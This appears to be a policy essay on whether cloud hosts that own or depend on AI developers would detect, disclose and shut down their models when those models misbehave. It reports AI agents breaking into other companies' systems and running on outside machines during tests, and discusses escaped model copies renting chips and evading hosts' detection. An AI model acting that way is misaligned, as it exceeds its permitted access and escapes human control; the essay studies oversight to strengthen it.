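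Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that could get round this difficulty, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could stage incidents on a host's machines, for instance by running an agent that tries to break into a dummy company. If the host reported six of 20 staged incidents, outsiders would know that it misses or conceals most of them, without having to prove which. The exercise would also measure how long the host took to cut the agent off. But hosts might learn to recognise the tests, and the break-ins during Irregular's exercises show what a badly isolated test agent can do.

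The regulator in Gujarat also had the power to punish factories. In the year before the study, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Accurate reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them.

### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before the switch. Afterwards S&P's rose to match them, but only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

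The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which fits slightly generous readings of doubtful cases better than outright lying. A host could be similarly generous when deciding whether an ambiguous alarm is worth pursuing.

Hosts may also own shares in the company they are judging, and credit ratings offer evidence of how ownership can affect judgment. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P or Fitch to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The Financial Times reported that, in an earlier version of the study, Moody's took 71 days longer than S&P on average to downgrade bonds linked to its large shareholders. Moody's replied that shareholders'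 other investments had no bearing on its ratings. If the study is right, Moody's favored these companies even though it had no money in them itself. Amazon holds its Anthropic shares directly, so it has a more immediate reason to be lenient.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is limited because a rating can be checked. The agency publishes its opinion, a second agency rates the same bond, and the borrower eventually repays or defaults. A compute provider normally publishes nothing about its customers' models, so nobody can tell whether it judges them too favorably.

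Changing who pays for an assessment may also just replace one conflict of interest with another. In the working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suited investors whose rules made risky bonds cheaper to hold if they were rated well. Similarly, a checker of AI hosts that depended on government funding might be lenient with a developer the government favoured.

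### Who chooses the AI companies' auditors

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

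Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month. Their board committees aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Each company will apparently choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies due for auditing, drafted the terms.

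Amazon, the largest outside shareholder in Anthropic, and Microsoft, the largest corporate shareholder in OpenAI, sent people to the White House but didn't sign the accord. The accord covers Google, but it is addressed to companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Google could argue that when it sells Claude through its cloud, Anthropic is the one deploying it.

Of the three things a host must do, the accord mostly helps with detection, and only within the companies that signed it. The reports go to the company's own directors, who must make sure the problem is fixed. Coverage of the accord mentions no duty to tell customers or withdraw a model. The text allows for later laws based on it, and a federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*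 (2026). Lawmakers who take up the accord could improve it a great deal by changing who appoints the auditor.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and tests, would see more than a visiting auditor. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator who can read a model's transcripts has information that the host of a leased cluster lacks, so a good evaluator would make the host's lack of information matter less. But Irregular also had close access, and it left the announcements to its customers. An evaluator is more believable if the developer can't end the contract after a bad report or veto publication.

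State laws on AI auditing, such as Illinois's SB 315, will do little for independence if the audited company can shop around for an auditor. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol in a public register through which people could report their misconduct. That would help expose bad auditors, but Gujarat's auditors had state certificates and still filed false reports. Another 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify models, which would give developers some protection in court. If several such bodies compete for developers' business, each has a reason to be lenient.

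Hosts have also begun to write standards for themselves. Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative in November with more than 40 organisations, including Adobe, Mastercard and the accounting firm KPMG. The initiative aims to develop open standards that would let a business reconstruct what an AI agent did between a request and a result. Microsoft plans to give its customers this record in a form that other companies' security tools can use. A bank with its own record of an agent's actions would not have to wait for Microsoft to report a fault. But Microsoft would still have a large say in what the record contains, and it has a stake in OpenAI's models looking safe.

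A version closer to the Gujarat reform need not cost much. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's computing bill, at its mid-2026 rate of spending, would raise about $22 million a year, enough to pay about 75 evaluators $300,000 each. A public body could assign the evaluators to hosts and developers at random and have a second team repeat a sample of their work.

### Proposals for hosts tied to developers

Heim and colleagues proposed several further measures in 2024, some for all compute providers and some for those with close ties to a developer. The table shows how much each might help with the three tasks.

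| Proposal | Detecting a fault | Disclosing it | Shutting the model down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations and spot checks | Tests the host's records and alarms | Makes silence riskier | No direct effect | Inspectors need expertise and access |
| Whistleblower scheme | No help if nobody noticed | Lets staff bypass their managers | No direct effect | Staff may own shares too |
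| Licence to operate | Can set minimum monitoring | Can require reports | Can require a working off switch | Too drastic to withdraw |
| Independence rules | Little effect | Weakens the motive for silence | Weakens the motive to wait | The host may lose technical access |
| Antitrust limits on partnerships | Little effect | Weakens the motive for silence | Weakens the motive to wait | Slow, and leaves Google and Gemini as they are |

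A whistleblower scheme is probably the best value of these, because it raises the chance of exposure by giving the people who know a personal reason to report. In the earlier example, a manager kept quiet partly to protect a $200,000 bonus. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If a host paid a $10 million penalty under a similar scheme, an employee who reported it would get at least $1 million. California's SB 53 protects some developers' safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer at a cloud company who reports a customer's model doesn't clearly qualify. A reward wouldn't have helped in July 2026, because apparently no host had noticed anything to report.

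Licences could cover all three tasks, and Heim and colleagues compare them to the licences held by companies that run critical infrastructure. But withdrawing Amazon's licence would cut off banks and hospitals as well as Claude, so Amazon would know that the regulator wouldn't do it. A separate licence for hosting frontier models would be easier to suspend.

Heim and colleagues look to prudential banking rules for ways to keep providers independent. International standards generally bar a bank from exposing more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower. SpaceX, which reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, would exceed a similar cap on the share of revenue a host may earn from one developer. Microsoft, which gets about 11% from OpenAI, would be well under the cap unless it applied to its cloud division alone.

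### Laws that put duties on hosts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing to train the biggest models, and to keep records for seven years. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything such a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was.

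SB 1047 would have required hosts to be able to switch off a customer, but it didn't say when they had to do so. It would have capped a cluster operator's civil penalty at $10 million for a set of related violations, far less than the $13 billion that a later exposure costs the host in the invented example. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, doesn't require hosts to be able to switch off customers.

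The main federal proposal concerns cloud providers' foreign customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify each one's identity and report any that trained a very large model with potentially dangerous abilities. The proposal would also have let Commerce order a provider to restrict foreign customers with a pattern of malicious hacking. Part of it rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest mainly on an order Trump signed in 2021, but Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule.

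Like other identity checks, the rule might have hindered an escaped model but not one running in its own developer's account. The Remote Access Security Act, a newer bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, has the same gap. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips through the cloud. The bill is meant to keep computing power from China and does not address whether a host would report its own partner's model.

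### Separating hosts from developers

The most direct remedy is to stop hosts from owning shares in developers, but its effect depends on what happens to the hosting contracts. In the invented example, a host without shares acted sooner than a part-owner when its contract was small, but later when the contract was large. A law that made Amazon sell its shares but left its contract of over $100 billion in place might therefore make Amazon slower to act.

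A forced sale would also be slow, because Amazon's Anthropic shares are worth far more than all the stock investors bought when the company went public.

The usual objection to separation is that it would cut off investment. That objection is weaker for Anthropic than it was in 2023, because the company can now raise money from the public. But Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic up to $50 billion more between them, and a new developer without revenue or a stock market listing might find no one except a compute provider willing to pay for its chips. If fewer developers could start up, the existing ones would have less competition.

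For Google, separation would mean splitting Gemini from the data centres that run it. The new cloud company would have less reason to protect the model, but it would also lose access to the transcripts and reasoning that Google can now examine. Given how much OpenAI missed in its own records, sending inspectors into a combined company may be more useful than breaking it up.

A milder measure would let hosts keep their shares but forbid them to tie investment to spending on their own cloud. Microsoft and Amazon in effect imposed such ties. Jing notes that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over the spending requirements, and that smaller providers such as CoreWeave lack the capital to compete for such deals. Developers could then move their work more freely, which would make hosts less dependent on a guaranteed customer but also let developers leave a host that asks awkward questions.

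### Spreading a developer across several clouds

Anthropic and OpenAI already use several hosts, mostly because no single one can supply enough chips. This also gives more than one chance of a warning about a safety problem. Suppose a fault appears on three hosts' clouds, and each host independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 66%. That chance is lower if each host expects another to report it first, and it is only 30% if the fault appears on just one cloud.

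Smaller contracts should also make each host less afraid of losing the customer. If several hosts sell the same model, a regulator could compare their incident reports, much as Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings of the same bond. If Amazon reported far fewer incidents with Claude per million requests than a host with a smaller stake in Anthropic, the regulator would have reason to check Amazon's records. Differences between the hosts' customers might explain some of the gap.

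Using several hosts mainly weakens security and control. Every extra host keeps a copy of the model's weights that somebody might steal, and engineers have to adapt the software to different chips. Each host also sees less of the developer's work. Switching a model off completely requires every host to act, so the model keeps running until the least willing host agrees. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information in a form that protects customers' privacy, but warn that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

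### Surveillance, and power over rivals

If any rule makes providers monitor their customers, governments can ask for the results. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers who fear this may move to providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody checks for dangerous models.

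Heim and colleagues would limit oversight to the few companies working at the frontier and have hosts report only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. These limits are fair for a leased cluster, where the customer is a single large company and the host mostly measures chips and electricity. They are less adequate for a managed model service, where a host looking for misbehaving agents would be reading the prompts of law firms, hospitals and individuals. Automatic monitoring that keeps data only briefly would intrude less, but it can leave too little evidence to investigate, as happened with Google+.

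A duty to shut down dangerous models would also give hosts more power over customers they compete with. Jing warns that SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by degrading its service, restricting its capacity or raising the prices it pays, and that this possibility alone may change how Anthropic behaves. If the law also required SpaceX to cut off any model it judged dangerous, SpaceX could cite that duty to justify cutting off Anthropic's models when doing so would help its own model, Grok.

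Heim and colleagues want any enforcement scheme to include an appeal and a chance to correct the fault. An appeal takes days, which is too slow while a model is attacking someone. A host could instead be allowed to disconnect a model for, say, 48 hours if it sends its evidence to the regulator at once, and the regulator could then decide whether the model stays off. The rules would also have to specify who pays for a mistaken shutdown. If the host has to compensate the developer every time, it will abuse the power less often, but an honest host will also wait for stronger evidence. A public fund could pay when the host acted in good faith, though the regulator would then have to judge the motives of a company that had just disconnected a competitor's model.

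## How much does the conflict reduce a provider's value as a defender?

The value of these safeguards depends on how much protection the conflict removes. On one view it removes very little, because the companies that own most of the chips could overwhelm a dangerous AI system even if some of them hesitated.

### The argument from greater resources

Mark Zuckerberg, one of the owners, made the newest version of this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, the same month Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company. He accepts that criminals will have capable AI, but argues that defenders "will also have more compute" and can therefore get much more intelligence out of the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models too. According to Time, he wrote in 2024 that governments and institutions with more compute could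 check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

Zuckerberg was writing mainly about people who misuse AI, but his argument can be extended to a system that nobody controls. The argument is that such a system would start with few chips, while law-abiding companies own most of the others and could run enough protective AI to block its attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the more guarded case that the largest investors in compute will keep producing the strongest models and could use them for defence, but that their success depends on how much easier attack is than defence, how far ahead they are, and what regulation allows.

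Having more machines helps in some contests between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that defenders can easily spot and block an attacker who sends too much traffic from one machine. But many of the most damaging attacks need only a laptop, and each extra machine a defender runs gives attackers another target.

A provider's chips also help with defence only if the provider uses them for it, and most are already in use for other things. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so using that half for defence would mean interrupting customers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, suggests in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that a fixed, sufficiently large share of compute should always go to safety research, monitoring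 and mitigation. Defenders could then use that share without a new decision in each emergency. Someone would still have to decide to cut off a model, even though doing so takes hardly any compute.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed, and puts the world total at about 20 million. The company figures in the table are Epoch AI's, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

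| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Shares in Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Yes |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Yes |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | None reported |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | None reported |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | 5% | None reported |

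These shares may have changed. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI compute to roughly triple in 2026. If it does, about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year will have been added after this count.

Ownership figures also overstate how much compute the defenders control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented machines to the cloud company, not the developer using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and estimates that they used about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, respectively, at the end of 2025. Together that is about 15% of the world total. If one of their models went wrong inside its own cluster, the ownership figures would still count the chips it was running on as part of the defence.

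### Four kinds of dangerous model

A host's usefulness depends on whose model is causing the trouble and where it is running.

| Whose model, and where | What the host can see | Motive to act | Control of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's, on the host's machines | Bills, chip use and traffic, perhaps under a false name | Strong, because the host loses only a small customer | The host can close the account |
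| A rival's, on another company's machines | Only what reaches the host's own network | Strong, and perhaps too strong if the host sells a substitute | None, though the host can block traffic and raise an alarm |
| A funded developer's, on the host's machines | Little on a leased cluster; potentially prompts and answers on a managed service | Mixed, because the host's shares and rent are at risk | The host can cut off a whole cluster, or withdraw the model from its managed service |
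| The host's own | Everything, including the model's written reasoning | Mixed, because the host loses most by withdrawing it but also takes most of the blame | Complete |

The host tends to see the most where it also has the most to lose, and most of a funded developer's computing happens where the host has less precise control over access. Epoch AI estimates that the services cloud companies run themselves would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute, making them about a fifth of the enlarged total. In these services, the developer may lack operational control, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the host can withdraw a single model. The other four-fifths is in clusters where Anthropic runs the software and the host can only cut off everything at once.

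The scale of the possible harm also differs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that a loss of control is more severe when the AI has more computing power. An escaped copy might rent a thousand chips before anyone noticed, whereas Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana campus alone at the end of 2025. Hosts therefore have the clearest motive to stop the systems with the least compute, although a small system could do great damage with an attack that needs only a laptop.

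### A worked estimate

Suppose that responsible providers own 80 of the world's 100 units of AI compute, slightly more than the five hyperscalers' actual share. Suppose also that each provider acts in time, meaning before serious harm occurs, with probability 0.9 against a stranger's model and 0.5 against a model it owns or funds. Both probabilities are guesses. The expected compute on the defenders' side is

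80 × 0.9 = 72 units against strangers' models

80 × 0.5 = 40 units against models the providers own or fund

On these assumptions, the conflict removes 32 units, or 44% of the protection. The remaining 40 units still seem ample, since they are twice what everyone else in the world owns.

But that comparison treats all compute as interchangeable. Suppose the dangerous model is running in one provider's data centre, on 5 of the 80 units. Only that provider can cut the power. If it does nothing, the owners of the other 75 units can filter the model's traffic, repair software and warn possible victims, but the model keeps its 5 units. The chance that the host stops the model is 50%, and it wouldn't change if the other providers owned ten times as much compute.

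If the host doesn't act, other providers can't legally break into its data centre and act in its place. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point about defensive AI in general, which is that the people and companies controlling it have to obey the law, and the law may forbid a "good AI" from stopping a bad one. A government could order the host to act, but only if it knew about the problem.

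The figure of 72 may also be too high. OpenAI's agents used a machine at Modal for several days in July, and there is no public sign that Modal noticed, although it had no known stake in OpenAI. If hosts noticed only 40% of such intruders, the defenders' expected compute against models from developers they have no stake in would be at most 32 units, even if their motives were perfect. Poor visibility could reduce protection more than the conflict of interest does.

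### How quickly a host would have to decide

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over roughly 108 hours, or nearly three a minute. At that rate, the agents would take about 160 actions in the hour or so that Britain's AI Security Institute needed to contain a misbehaving model in its own test. They would take about 900 in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first steps to stop the tests, and nearly 4,000 in the day between Amazon's warning about Fable 5 and the model's withdrawal.

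Counting actions exaggerates the danger somewhat, because many fail or do no harm. The decisions also differed, since the institute was stopping its own test, while Fable's withdrawal involved a government and a product sold worldwide. Still, a host that had to consult its lawyers and the managers of a developer's account would probably take closer to a day than an hour. Barak sees this as a general problem, because AI systems communicate and decide much faster than human institutions adapt.

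A conflict of interest can make a host useless as a defender by delaying it, even if it never refuses to act. If an attack does its serious damage within six hours, a host that always acts after a day has zero probability of acting in time in the worked estimate, however sincere it is. In such a case, agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies disconnecting a model would help more than having more chips.

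### What hosts have in their favour

A host is likely to be an early victim of a model running on its machines, because its network is within easy reach. That should give it a reason to act regardless of any contract. This reason may be weaker than it seems. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests within days of its own agents knocking out an internal service, so a victim may be satisfied once its systems work again. A cloud company might respond more forcefully, since an attack on its network could also affect customers outside AI research, such as banks and hospitals.

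Rivals, customers and researchers are also watching, which makes exposure more likely and gives a provider less reason to stay silent. But outsiders usually see an attack before they know its source, as Hugging Face did. Zuckerberg proposes that developers share new models with the government while still training them. Reviewers who own no shares in the developer could then find some faults before the model reaches customers.

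A host that owns the chips can also demand cooperation. The Indiana campus supplied about 42% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. If Amazon had threatened to disconnect the campus unless Anthropic fixed a fault, Anthropic could hardly have ignored the threat, even if Amazon's shares carried no votes. Anthropic has since added other hosts, which reduces Amazon's power over it. A host that carried out such a threat would also risk losing the money Anthropic spends with it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

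The best point in the providers' favour is that the conflict does not weaken their work against outside threats. They can still evict criminals, refuse to rent to an escaped copy of a model and help victims recover. If half of the danger came from outsiders' models and half from models the providers own or fund, the expected figure would be 56 units, midway between 72 for the first group and 40 for the second. If nine-tenths came from outsiders' models, it would be about 69, and the conflict would hardly matter.

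Nobody knows the right proportions. Most of the break-ins by misbehaving models that companies disclosed in 2026 began in tests of a developer's own models, and none is known to have started with an escaped copy renting machines. This suggests that the lower figure is closer for misbehaving models, though the higher one is probably closer for criminals' misuse of AI.

### When several hosts fail together

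An average of 40 units could mean that about half of the providers act in each emergency, or that all of them act in one and none in the next. Suppose four providers own 20 units each, the same faulty model runs on all four clouds, and each provider acts in time with probability 0.5. The table compares three ways their decisions might be related. In the middle row, the developer persuades the providers in half of all emergencies that the fault is minor, and each provider then acts with probability 0.1. In the other half, each acts with probability 0.9.

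| Hosts' decisions | Average units | Chance that no host acts | Chance that every host acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 6% | 6% |
| Often influenced by the same developer | 40 | 33% | 33% |
| Always the same | 40 | 50% | 50% |

The average is the same in every row, but the chance that no host acts rises from 6% to 33% when the hosts often listen to the same developer. That is a serious loss if the public needs one host to warn it. A complete shutdown requires every host to switch the model off, which is more likely when their decisions are correlated.

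Some correlation is likely. Copies of a model share its faults, so the same problem can appear on several clouds at once. The hosts may also rely on the same explanation from the developer, and a fall in the developer's share price would hurt all its shareholders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all own shares in Anthropic, together owned about 55% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

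Shared ownership of a developer weakens Zuckerberg's argument that safety will come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another. Companies that own shares in the same developer compete less than they appear to, at least when the question is whether to take that developer's model off the market.

These providers still compete, and after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, they seem unlikely to always make the same decisions. Meta and Oracle together have about 16% of the world's AI compute and no reported shares in Anthropic, so they could judge a fault in Claude more freely. But neither is known to host Anthropic's models, so they would have no records of what Claude had done.
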